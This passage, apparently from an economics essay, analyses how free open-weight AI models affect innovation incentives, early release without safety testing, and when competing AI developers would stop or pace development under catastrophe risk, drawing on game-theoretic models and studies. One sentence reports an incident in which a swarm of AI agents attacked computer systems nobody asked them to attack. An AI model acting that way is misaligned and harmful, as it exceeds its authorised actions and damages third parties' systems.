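| 6 months | 0.24 | 0.01 | 81% | 0.38 |
| 3 months | 0.12 | Below 0.01 | 94% | 0.23 |

When copying takes a year, firms that are level each work less than half as hard as they do when nobody copies, but they are level more than three times as often, and the frontier moves faster. When copying takes three months, the firms are nearly always level and make little effort to get ahead.

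A trailing floor resembles a high imitation rate h, with a lag of 1/h. Unlike copying between two firms, it also gives customers the older technology for free. Suppose that without a floor, nobody copies and level rivals avoid a price war, earning $25 million each. The frontier then advances 0.38 times a year. Adding a floor raises h and eliminates level rivals' profits, because everything they could sell is available for free. The frontier then advances 0.46 times a year if the lag is one year, 0.38 times if it is six months, and 0.23 times if it is three months.

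A fixed floor speeds up progress only once. In the top row of the table, a follower takes 2.4 years on average to catch up, and the frontier does not advance during that time. If someone unexpectedly publishes the leader's technology, the follower catches up at once, and one of the firms pulls ahead after six months on average. From then on the floor is a step below the frontier and has no further effect.

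### How far the result carries over

The rise in growth in part of the table depends on limiting the lead to one step. Aghion, Harris and colleagues also simulate leads of any size, with improvements of 13.5 percent and other figures chosen to match American growth and research spending. In most of their cases, a little copying still speeds up growth, and very easy copying always brings growth close to zero. But when the two firms' products are perfect substitutes and improvements are not very large, any copying slows growth. A downloaded model is a perfect substitute for the same model sold by its developer, so AI may well fit this exception.

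The effect of a floor also depends on whether it trails the leader by a fixed number of steps or a fixed amount of time. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues justify the one-step limit by assuming that whenever a leader advances, its follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology. A free model always exactly one generation behind the leader would have the same effect, and the leader would gain nothing by releasing a new generation. If the free model is instead always six months behind, a leader that works faster gets further ahead of it, as in the earlier example of a lead that settles at 12 or 18 points.

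A model by Mookherjee and Ray (1991), which Aghion, Harris and colleagues describe in a footnote, may be the closest thing to a trailing floor in this literature. In it, one dominant firm decides when to adopt innovations, while its newest technology gradually spreads to a fringe of small competitors. Faster spreading sometimes makes the dominant firm innovate sooner, to pull further ahead of them.

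A leader can also protect itself by withholding innovations. Aghion, Harris and colleagues tried a version in which followers learn only from technology already in use. Leaders sometimes shelved an innovation to keep it from being copied, though never one that put them only one step ahead. A developer facing a trailing floor might similarly keep its best model for its own use. The frontier would then be further ahead of the floor than the public could tell.

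### Competition and patents in Britain

In the step-by-step model, tougher competition lowers π₀, the profit of level rivals. Level rivals then work harder to get ahead, but followers have less reason to catch up. In the example where nobody copies, cutting π₀ from $25 million to zero slows the frontier from 0.38 to 0.34 advances a year. When copying takes a year on average, the same cut speeds it up from 0.33 to 0.46, because copying brings followers level anyway and the extra effort of level rivals matters more.

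As competition increases from a low level, innovation may therefore rise and then fall, a pattern known as the inverted U. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues looked for it among 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by the industry's average profit margin after the cost of capital, with a lower margin indicating more competition. They had 354 observations, each of one industry in one year.

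In their preferred estimate, patenting peaks in industries with a margin of about 5 percent, close to the median. It is about 36 percent lower at a margin of 10 percent and about 20 percent lower at 2 percent. Because innovation can itself change margins, they repeated the analysis using shifts in competition that came from policy, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, and the curve hardly changed. They also found wider technological gaps in more competitive industries, as the model predicts.

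Later work has made the inverted U look less general. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers, and suggested that the British result differed because British rivals were more often level with each other in technology. Correa (2012) reanalysed the British data and found a positive relationship up to 1982 and none afterwards. In the original paper, the curve was not statistically significant when innovation was measured by research spending instead of patents, although fewer firms reported that spending.

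If the curve holds for AI, a floor that cut margins from 10 percent to 5 would encourage research, but cutting them further would discourage it. However, margins can fall for many reasons, and the British data don't separate free copying from the other causes.

### The same game in a laboratory

In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) set the degree of competition themselves so they could isolate its effect on innovation. They paired up students in Zurich and let one member of each pair invest in each round. An investment of 40, for instance, gave a 40 percent chance of moving up one step, and the cost rose with the square of the investment. The leader earned 200 points a round and the follower earned nothing. Level players earned 100 points each without competition and nothing under full competition.

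In an experiment with 86 participants, a game had either a 10 or an 80 percent chance of ending after each round. The comparison uses first-round choices because only in that round did chance alone determine who was level and who was behind.

| Effect of full competition on investment | Long games | Short games |
|---|---|---|
| Level players | up 35% | up 28% |
| Players who were behind | down 20% | down 42% |

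Players who were level invested more to escape competition, while those behind invested less because catching up was no longer worthwhile. Those behind were less discouraged in long games, where a player who catches up has time to take the lead.

In another experiment, 118 participants played games of 50 rounds. The leading player in each pair reached an average level of 11.7 without competition, 12.2 when players at the same level earned 50 points each, and 13.5 under full competition. Innovation rose with each increase in competition, with no sign of the decline at high competition expected under an inverted U.

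If customers can get for free what two equally advanced firms are selling, those firms are effectively under full competition, so the experiment is a fair test of that part of a floor's effect. It doesn't test faster copying, because players who were behind got the same bonus of 30 percentage points on their chance of success in every treatment. The leader's 200 points also never shrank, whereas a developer's profits would shrink with a free model close behind it.

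### Why protecting large leads can speed up research

The models so far assume that copying is equally easy whatever the size of the lead. Acemoglu and Akcigit let the ease of copying depend on the lead. They find that the law should protect large leads and leave small ones open to copying, even though leaders far ahead do little research.

A leader's incentive to innovate depends on how much its next step would add to the value of its lead. In an invented example, a one-step lead is worth $30 million to a firm and a two-step lead $50 million, so the second step adds $20 million. If the law makes one-step leads easy to copy, a one-step lead may be worth only $15 million, and the second step adds $35 million. If the law instead makes leads of two steps or more easy to copy, a two-step lead may be worth only $35 million, and the second step adds $5 million. Acemoglu and Akcigit call this the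 trickle-down effect, because protecting large leads also encourages leaders whose leads are still small.

In the main simulation, a single innovation is enough for a follower to catch up. The best policy ends patent protection at a rate of 0.71 a year for a one-step lead and 0.08 for a two-step lead, and never ends it for larger leads. Under this policy, growth rises from 1.86 to 2.04 percent a year, although fewer people work in research and followers don't work harder. A follower one step behind cuts its effort from 0.22 to 0.12, because it can expect to copy the leader soon anyway.

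Acemoglu and Akcigit also simulate industries where followers close the gap one step at a time and the law can require a leader to license its technology for a fee. The table gives growth under the policy that maximises welfare, where welfare includes the benefit of lower prices as well as growth.

| | Strongest protection | Same rule for every lead | Rule depends on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent expiry, catching up in one innovation | 1.86% | 1.86% | 2.04% |
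| Patent expiry, catching up step by step | 2.5% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Compulsory licences, catching up step by step | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% |

When licence fees depend on the size of the lead, a follower pays more than twice as much to copy a leader that is five steps ahead as to copy one that is two steps ahead. Growth is no higher than under the strongest protection, but consumption starts out much higher. Leaders wouldn't grant such licences voluntarily, because a leader loses more from being copied than its follower gains. Growth rises from 2.5 to 3.3 percent if followers can build directly on the leader's technology and overtake it, at the risk of a penalty that increases with the lead.

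Acemoglu and Akcigit mention a real case that might fit. Microsoft's research spending rose relative to the industry average from the mid-1980s, then began to decline after the US government brought its antitrust case in 1998. The relative spending of other large software companies also declined, although they stood to gain from a weaker Microsoft. These companies may have concluded that a dominant position was worth less, but Acemoglu and Akcigit point out that smaller firms may simply have spent more, or the causes may have been unrelated.

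A fixed floor roughly matches the policy they recommend. A developer at or just above the floor has little that customers will pay for, while a developer far above it keeps its full advantage. A trailing floor does nearly the opposite. It leaves leads shorter than the lag intact and cuts longer ones down to the lag, which removes the large leads that make small ones worth extending. By this reasoning, a trailing floor would discourage research even among developers only slightly ahead of it.

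### Growth without accidents

All these models treat faster innovation as a benefit, and none includes the possibility of a disaster. In *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights*, Jovanovic and Wang (2025) likewise find that slowing the spread of ideas to give innovators a longer lead reduces welfare where patents protect them poorly. They calibrated their model to 18 American industries, including cars and personal computers, where a faster spread of ideas is unlikely to be catastrophic.

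If each advance of the frontier carried a 1 percent risk of disaster, the yearly risk for the cases in the first table would be about 0.34 percent without copying, 0.46 percent with a lag of one year and 0.23 percent with a lag of three months. The lag that is best for growth would therefore be the most dangerous. This assumes that firms ignore the risk when they choose how hard to work. Someone worried about the speed of AI development might also prefer a flat licence fee, which lowers growth from 2.5 to 2.1 percent and makes existing products cheaper, to the fee that restores growth.

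Firms in these models also have no safety tests to skip, so a discouraged follower can only do less research. A real firm might take more risks instead, as people who fell behind did in Domingos and Han's race experiment.

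## Early release when rivals build on the same base

In the model of Choi and colleagues, two firms have each finished an AI product and must choose when to release it. Neither firm knows whether its own product is safe, and either can skip testing.

### Release now or test first

The model has two periods. Each product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns a fixed profit in each period when it is alone on the market, and two products on sale together share the market. An unsafe product causes an accident on release. The firm then pays a liability L, which may be much less than the harm to society, and withdraws the product.

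A firm that waits spends the first period testing its product. The test catches an unsafe product with probability β and never misclassifies a safe one. Waiting can leave the firm with less of the market, because a firm that releases first keeps a share k, more than half, if its rival joins later. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to user data, which improves the product, and to the difficulty of switching products.

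The two products' hidden faults may also be correlated. The correlation ρ runs from 0, when the faults are independent, to 1, when the products are either both safe or both unsafe. The probability that both are safe is

$$(1-\lambda)(1-\lambda+\rho\lambda).$$

The dollar examples in this section are illustrative and apply the paper's formulas. Suppose a safe product earns $120 million a period, an accident costs the firm $100 million, and each product has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe. The first firm to release keeps 80 percent of the market, the test is perfect, and both periods count equally. A 60 percent risk is high, but a 10 percent risk poses the same dilemma if an accident costs more than nine times the profit.

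If only one firm releases immediately, it expects to lose $12 million in the first period (0.4 × 120 − 0.6 × 100). It hopes to recover this loss through a larger market share later, but releasing early increases its share only if both products are safe. If its own product is unsafe, the firm has to withdraw it. If the rival's product is unsafe, the rival's test keeps that product off the market, and the firm gets every customer whenever it releases. If both are safe, releasing early gives the firm 80 percent of the market instead of 50, an extra share worth $36 million.

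Correlated faults make it more likely that both products are safe. The chance is 16 percent if faults are independent and 40 percent if they are fully shared, because then if one product is safe, so is the other. The expected gain from releasing first rises from $5.8 million to $14.4 million, which is more than the $12 million loss. If the rival also releases at once, the two firms split the first-period market, and each expects to lose only $6 million in that period.

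| Correlation of faults | Chance both are safe | Net gain from releasing at once if the rival tests | Net gain from releasing at once if the rival releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | −$6.2 million | −$0.2 million | Both test |
| 0.5 | 28% | −$1.9 million | $4.1 million | Both test or both release |
| 1 | 40% | $2.4 million | $8.4 million | Both release |

In the bottom row, each firm expects $18 million, although each would expect $24 million if both tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, meaning that both firms release early even though their joint profit would be highest if neither did.

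The middle row is a coordination problem. Each firm would get $31.2 million if both tested and $25.2 million if both released early, but each may release early because it expects the other to. In the example, this race driven by fear of missing out can happen at any correlation between about 0.03 and 0.72.

In general, with a perfect test and a profit of 1 per period, the expected gain from releasing first is

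$$G=\delta(1-\lambda)(1-\lambda+\rho\lambda)\left(k-\tfrac12\right),$$

where δ is the weight of the second period. The expected first-period loss is λL − (1 − λ). Both firms release if G is larger than this loss, both test if G is less than half of it, and a race driven by fear of missing out is possible in between.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a similar response to rivals. It says the company might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment. The clause applies only after a rival releases such a system, whereas in the model the expectation of a release is enough to trigger the response.

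### Letting a rival find the faults

If the test is unreliable, a firm may prefer to learn from its rival's release. Suppose that faults are fully shared, the test catches only half of them, and the first firm keeps 60 percent of the market. If both firms wait, each expects only $1.5 million, because many unsafe products pass the test. If one releases at once, it expects $16.8 million. The other firm then expects $19.2 million if it enters only after the product proves safe, but $18 million if it also releases at once, so it waits. The pair's combined expected payoff is the same as if both had released at once, because one trial reveals as much as two when the faults are identical.

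With a better test, both firms may wait. If the test catches 88 percent of faults, a firm expects to earn $17.2 million when both wait and $16.8 million when it goes first. Neither goes first, although together they would earn $36 million if one did and only $34.5 million if both wait. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for the firms' joint profit. When an accident would do very great harm and the two periods count equally, they find that society does best if neither firm releases early.

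Suppose that, in the model, an accident costs a firm as much as a safe product earns in a period. When the risk λ is below 50 percent, releasing at once is in the firms' joint interest. If the first firm keeps 75 percent of the market, a race to the bottom can occur when λ is between 50 and 60 percent, and insufficient entry when it is between 60 and 73 percent. Above 73 percent, the products are so risky that neither firm releases early, whether or not they coordinate. If the first firm keeps 60 percent of the market, a race to the bottom can occur only when λ is between 50 and about 55 percent.

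These regimes show which distortion can occur, but whether it does depends on the test and the correlation. A race driven by fear of missing out can also occur in the insufficient-entry regime.

### Two products on one free model

Choi and colleagues suggest that governments support open-weight AI, because cheap alternatives would weaken the first-mover advantage. They also warn that too many systems are adapted from the same few models. They don't work out what happens when both rivals build on the same free model, so the calculations below for a public floor are not theirs.

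Suppose a base model has a 50 percent chance of a serious fault, and each firm's work on it has a 20 percent chance of adding another. Each product is then safe with probability 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, as before. Both products are safe 16 percent of the time if each firm has its own base, but 32 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) if they share a public one, which gives a correlation of 0.67 between the safety of the two products. Sharing a base also doubles the expected gain from releasing first, to $11.5 million, so firms that would both have tested may now both release early.

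More generally, if the base is faulty with probability a, sharing it multiplies the expected gain from releasing first by 1/(1 − a). With a perfect test, a floor therefore weakens the incentive to rush only if it reduces the first-mover advantage, k − ½, by more than a fraction a. In the example, the first firm's share would have to fall from 80 percent to below 65 percent. If the base had only a 10 percent chance of a fault, the share would only have to fall below 77 percent. Correlation is therefore a weak reason to worry about a base that is probably sound, but it becomes a stronger one as the probability of a fault rises.

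When tests are poor, a shared base can also give a firm a reason to wait, because the firm can learn more about its own product from a rival's release. If the first-mover advantage is small, the firm can gain more by watching the rival than by keeping up with it.

It isn't clear how much correlation a public base would add. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two base models on each other's instruction data and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, so a firm's own training may leave many inherited faults in place.

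Models with separate bases also make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. A shared base architecture was associated with only about 8 percentage points more agreement. In forecasting, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.68 between agents using the same model and 0.40 between agents using models from different families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These numbers are hard to compare because, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues, measured correlation depends on the choice of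 models, questions and baseline.

None of these studies measured safety faults. If a public base raised the correlation of faults from 0.40 to 0.68, the gain from releasing first in the example would rise from $9.2 million to $11.6 million. A fall in the first firm's share from 80 to 74 percent would cancel that increase.

How much a free model weakens the first-mover advantage probably depends on what the new product can do. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that about 40 percent of the users who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later, while later groups left much faster. It suggests that the early users stayed because they had found the first model that could do a task they needed. If that is right, a firm gains little by being first with a product that does what the free base already does, but may still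 gain a lot by being first with something new.

A new free model can also push a leading developer to release its own models sooner. The Hill reported that after DeepSeek released its open model R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the competition invigorating and wrote "we will pull up some releases." The remark doesn't show that OpenAI cut any tests.

Lower profits discourage early release if the cost of an accident stays the same. In the example with fully shared faults, both firms choose to test when a free substitute pushes the profit from a safe product below about $94 million a period. Lower profits would not have this effect if the main cost of an accident is lost future business, because that loss shrinks along with the profit.

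Choi and colleagues consider a related case in which profits fall only when both firms are selling. Each firm then has less reason to release early. In some cases, though, the firms' joint gain from early release falls even faster than each firm's own incentive, so a race to the bottom occurs under a wider range of conditions.

### Faults that the public finds first

People who already use the base may find some of its faults before either firm releases anything. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists outside scrutiny among the main benefits of open weights, because independent researchers can examine the model itself.

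In the example with a shared base, suppose repairs prompted by public use cut the chance of a base fault from 50 to 25 percent. Each product's risk falls from 60 to 40 percent, and the correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.5. But an untested release now has an expected first-period profit of $32 million instead of a loss of $12 million, so both firms skip the test. The repairs make the public safer if the firms would have raced anyway, but leave it worse off if both would have used a perfect test, which would have kept every unsafe product from release. The liability would now have to exceed about $266 million, instead of $100 million, to make testing each firm's best choice whatever its rival does.

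Firms can also learn whether the base is sound from its public use instead of a rival's release, so neither has to release first to find out. Public use doesn't expose faults that a firm adds itself, which may matter more if its product is far more capable than the base.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supplier that charges competing firms for access to one base model. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because its fees recover only part of the benefit. If the supplier earns nothing from access, as with a free base, the formulas imply that it does no additional safety work and each firm has to do its own. Tsoy's model covers errors such as unqualified advice but leaves out catastrophic risks. It is still a useful corrective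 to the model of Choi and colleagues, in which firms choose when to release but can't invest in making the product safer.

### Releases that can't be undone

Choi and colleagues' results depend heavily on their assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and stop the harm. With the original figures, a single firm that releases immediately expects to make $36 million over the two periods. If an unsafe product stayed on the market and the firm remained liable for it, the firm would expect to lose $24 million.

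A firm that publishes its model's weights can't withdraw them, but this makes it more careful only if it is liable for what the copies do. If its liability ends when it stops distributing the model, it still expects to make $36 million while the copies go on causing harm. A fault in a public base can also cause harm after both firms withdraw their products, because other people can go on running the base. As Tse and colleagues point out, a repaired version helps only those who adopt it.

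The model also leaves out staged release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) studies a developer that can give a new model first to defenders, such as people who protect computer systems, while attackers remain one generation behind. It finds that the effect on welfare depends on the capability gap between the two generations, not on the new model's absolute capability. An open-weight developer can give defenders the same head start, but only until it publishes the weights.

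## Deciding when to stop under a shared risk of disaster

The firms in Choi and colleagues' model have finished their products and choose only when to release them. Developers that are still building must also decide how far to go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he pointed to an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. By pacing he means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, rather than halting.

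Two papers by Fudenberg and Koh examine when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again, while in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, it can change speed at any time. In both papers, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

### The stopping rule

Suppose that while a firm advances, its capability y rises by one unit a year and disaster has a hazard rate of λ. The firm earns π(y) a year. If it stops, the danger ends and it earns π(y) forever, which is worth π(y)/r at a discount rate of r.

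Now suppose it carries on for a short time dt and then stops. Its later profits rise by π′(y)dt a year, which is worth π′(y)dt/r. But with probability λdt, a disaster destroys the whole π(y)/r. (The profit it earns during the wait makes up for receiving the rest a little later, so discounting has no other effect.) The firm does best to stop once

$$\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)} \le \lambda.$$

The left side is the proportional gain from advancing. If a firm earns $1 billion a year and one more unit of capability would add $100 million, the gain is 10 percent, and the firm stops if the hazard is 10 percent per unit or more. At that hazard, a firm that earns $100 million and could add $50 million keeps advancing. It would gain less money than the first firm, but it also has less to lose.

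### How far competition carries the frontier

With two firms, each one's profit also depends on its rival's capability. Fudenberg and Koh can't say exactly where the frontier ends up, but they bound it by applying the stopping rule to two special cases. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at its starting capability. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had the same capability and was about to stop too.

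The frontier can't pass the upper bound if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At the bound, a firm whose rival has just stopped would also want to stop. Each firm knows this, so it can stop without fear that the other will carry on. Below the bound, a firm that stops can't count on this, because its rival would keep going and take customers from it.

In one of the paper's examples, a firm's market grows at a rate of 30 percent per unit of its capability, and a firm that moves ahead of a rival of equal capability gains customers at a rate of a further 50 percent. The hazard starts at 0.2 per unit and rises by about half with each unit. The upper bound is 3.5 units, where the hazard reaches 0.8, and the lower bound is 1.9 units. In the equilibrium the paper constructs, both firms stop at the upper bound.

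The firms would do better if both stopped much sooner. If they advance in step, neither wins customers from the other, so their profits grow by only 30 percent per unit. By the paper's formulas, two firms that could commit to stopping together would stop at about 1.0 unit, with a 22 percent chance of disaster along the way. When they compete, they go on to 3.5 units, and the chance of disaster rises to 78 percent.

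The model assumes that a rival's progress never lowers the proportional gain from one's own progress, and often raises it. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races to stay in front so that its safety practices will influence others, it leads them to race as well.

### Seeing and trusting a rival

If firms can't see at once that a rival has stopped, the first to stop loses ground until the other notices, and the danger continues in the meantime.

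Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a very dangerous technology. If their unit of time is a year, the hazard is 1 a year, so a race lasts a year on average before disaster. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25 percent, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to detect that its rival has stopped. With a hazard of 0.6, the threshold is 7 years. So when each firm knows that the other is rational, even slow detection is enough to end the race.

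Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops whatever the danger. With an average detection time of two years, the paper's formulas give these results:

- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may all stop at once or all race, depending on what they expect of each other.
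- Above 17 percent, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems likely enough to hold out. At even odds, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because the race in this example is almost certainly fatal, and a firm loses little by betting on a rival that will probably turn out to be crazy.

Faster detection can make it harder for firms to stop together, because it encourages a firm to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, instead of stopping at an agreed time. When the chance that a rival is rational is about 8 percent, firms can stop together if detection takes longer than about 2.3 years, but not if it takes between seven months and 2.3 years. If detection takes less than seven months, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon.

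A trailing floor only copies the frontier and stops advancing when the leaders do, so it isn't a crazy rival in this sense. An open developer that could overtake the leaders and refused to stop would be a crazy rival.

### A fixed floor leaves the leader less to lose

Neither paper includes a public floor, so the calculations for one below are not Fudenberg and Koh's. Take a leader with no close rival and a fixed floor at capability x. The leader earns

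$$y-x+B,$$

in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, where B is its base profit. As in Taylor's formula, customers pay only for the improvement over the free model. One more unit of capability always adds $100 million, so the leader stops when

$$\frac{1}{y-x+B}=\lambda, \quad\text{that is, at}\quad y=x-B+\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

If the hazard is 0.1 per unit of progress and B is 2, a leader with no free competition (x = 0) stops at y = 8. It then earns $1 billion a year, and another unit would increase that by 10 percent, which equals the hazard. With a free model at x = 5, the leader earns only $500 million a year at y = 8, so another unit would increase its earnings by 20 percent, twice the hazard. It therefore continues until it earns $1 billion a year again, at y = 13. The extra five units carry a 39 percent chance of disaster.

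The floor reduces what the leader puts at risk with each step, without making progress more profitable in dollars. Base profit adds to what is at risk, so each extra $100 million of it makes the leader stop one unit sooner. If the free model also raised the leader's base profit by $500 million, perhaps by making its other businesses more productive, the leader would still stop at 8. If the free model instead eliminated the base profit, the leader would continue to 15.

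This example assumes a constant hazard, no danger after stopping, a leader already above the floor, and revenue that rises linearly with the lead. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If profit is instead exponential in capability, each unit of capability raises it by the same percentage. A fixed floor that cuts the leader's profit by 40 percent at every level of capability then leaves the leader with 40 percent less to lose and 40 percent less to gain from each step, so the proportional gain and the stopping point don't change.

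Under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, the exponential case is the limiting case. If the floor affects profit as a rival's capability does, it can only leave the leader's stopping point unchanged or push it further out.

The same effect appears in another of their examples, where two firms decide how much to sell and capability lowers their costs. Firms in a larger market stop sooner because each has higher profits to protect. In one illustration, the highest price any customer would pay is 5 and the upper bound on the frontier is 0.59 units. A free substitute worth 2 to every customer would lower that price to 3 and raise the upper bound to 1.10 units.

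A fixed floor may have no effect on two sellers above it whose products are equally good and who already undercut each other. Suppose each earns a base profit of $200 million while they are level, and pulling one unit ahead would bring in another $100 million. They keep racing until the hazard reaches 0.5 per unit, wherever the floor is, because each firm's price depends on its rival's product and not on the weaker free one. If the floor did halve their base profits, they would race until the hazard reached 1.

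So far, stopping has ended all danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after everyone stops. Stopping then avoids only the additional hazard that further progress would create, and the rule becomes

$$\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)} \le \frac{\lambda'(y)}{r+\lambda(y)},$$

where λ′ is the rise in the hazard rate from one more unit. A higher level of danger now prolongs the race, because the firm has a shorter future to protect. They call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

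A public floor could lead a developer to continue when it would otherwise stop, if free models were themselves dangerous. Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent, the permanent hazard is 2 percent a year, and another unit of capability would raise the hazard by one percentage point. The leader continues only if its percentage gain from that unit exceeds the added hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard. This threshold is 0.01/0.07, or about 14 percent, so a leader that would gain 12 percent stops. If misuse of free models adds another 3 percentage points to the hazard whatever the leader does, the threshold falls to 0.01/0.10, or 10 percent, and the same leader continues.

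### When the floor follows the leader

Now suppose the leader advances one unit a year and the floor trails it by L years, so the lead stays at L units. The leader earns L + B for as long as it keeps going. With a discount rate of 5 percent, a hazard of 2 percent a year and a B of 2, never stopping is worth

$$\frac{L+2}{0.05+0.02}.$$

If the leader stops now, the danger ends, but its extra income shrinks to nothing over L years as the floor catches up. It keeps its base profit, so stopping is worth

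$$\frac{2}{0.05}+\int_0^L (L-t)\,e^{-0.05t}\,dt = 40+20L-400\left(1-e^{-0.05L}\right).$$

| Lag of the floor | Value of never stopping | Value of stopping now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $3.21 billion | $4.00 billion |
| 6 months | $3.57 billion | $4.01 billion |
| 10 months | $4.05 billion | $4.03 billion |
| 1 year | $4.29 billion | $4.05 billion |
| 2 years | $5.71 billion | $4.19 billion |

The two values are equal at a lag of 0.82 years, or just under ten months. If the lag is shorter, the leader prefers to stop immediately. Its position is the same every year, so if stopping is better than racing forever, stopping now is better than stopping later.

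A fixed floor would have the opposite effect. With the same hazard and base profit, a leader would continue until it was 48 units ahead, because every step would add to its lead.

The ten months follow from a rule of thumb. The leader keeps racing if the premium its lead adds to profit, as a share of base profit B, is more than λ/r, which here is 0.02/0.05, or 40 percent. The rule comes from comparing the value of racing, (B + premium)/(r + λ), with the value of stopping, B/r, ignoring the short period in which the floor catches up. It holds whether profit rises linearly or exponentially with the lead, as long as the premium stays constant while the leader races.

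The result therefore depends on the leader keeping its base profit, B. If B is $400 million a year, the leader stops at any lag below about 20 months. If B is $100 million a year, it stops only if the lag is below five months. If the floor eliminates B, stopping leaves the leader with no profit once the free model catches up, so it keeps racing unless the lag is several decades.

The example also assumes that copying is harmless and that nobody else advances the frontier after the leader stops. If another developer carried on and kept the hazard at 2 percent, the leader would lose its premium without gaining any safety, so it would never stop, even if the lag were short enough to make stopping worthwhile for a lone leader.

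Real developers are more likely to delay than to stop for good. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of building it, until at least January 2027. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported a delay of at least six weeks in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026).

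In the lag example, a six-week pause reduces the lead by about 0.12 units. The lead recovers later because the floor also stops rising for six weeks when it reaches the level at which the leader paused. With a six-month lag, the pause costs the leader about $6 million in profit and saves it about $8 million in expected losses from disaster. With a one-year lag, the pause costs about $12 million and saves $10 million. If the floor were fixed, the leader would never regain the lost lead, and the pause would cost it about $12 million every year.

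These calculations leave out competitors. 爱范儿 reports that Amodei puts the usual gap between the leading American companies at a few months. A six-week delay could therefore use up much of a lead.

### Pausing until safety catches up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the firms' full speed. This research determines a safety threshold, the highest level of capability that is free of danger. When the frontier is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard that either stays constant or rises with the frontier's distance above the threshold. The hazard does not depend on how close behind the second firm is.

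Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing profile, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing profile. In the pacing profile, firms that are level advance together along the safety threshold, and if they are a little above it, they pause until it catches up. A firm that is behind races until it draws level. A firm that is ahead chooses its best response to that, which may be to slow down at once, to race a little further and then pause, or never to slow down.

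Illustrative figures show when each pattern is an equilibrium. Suppose a firm's profit grows by 10 percent a year if it advances at full speed, and shrinks by 6 percent a year if its rival does. Safety research moves at half speed, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

Two firms that race together increase their profits by 4 percent a year. If they pace together at half speed, their profits grow by 2 percent a year without danger, so they are better off pacing only if the hazard is above 2 percent a year. If a leader faces a rival that always races, slowing to half speed lets the rival catch up and reduces the leader's own profit growth by five points. The leader is therefore better off slowing down alone only if the hazard is above 5 percent a year.

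| Hazard above the safety threshold | Both firms race | Both firms pace |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| 2% to 5% a year | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 5% a year | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard. The same three regions then apply.

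In the top row, the firms race because both prefer racing, and no promise to pace together would hold. A hazard just below 2 percent a year is still very high for everyone else, since it adds up to a 17 percent chance of disaster in ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society. Rules that made them pay for more of that harm would also help.

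In the middle row, at a hazard of 3 percent, pacing is worth 33 times a firm's current yearly profit and racing 25 times. Both firms prefer to pace but may still race if each expects the other to. The threat of a race can keep them pacing. If both firms pace until one speeds up, and both race forever after that, neither gains by speeding up first.

In this model, two firms that can watch each other can pace themselves whenever both prefer that to racing, because a firm that speeds up provokes a race. The problem is therefore not the prisoner's dilemma described in a July 2026 Axios headline, "AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown".

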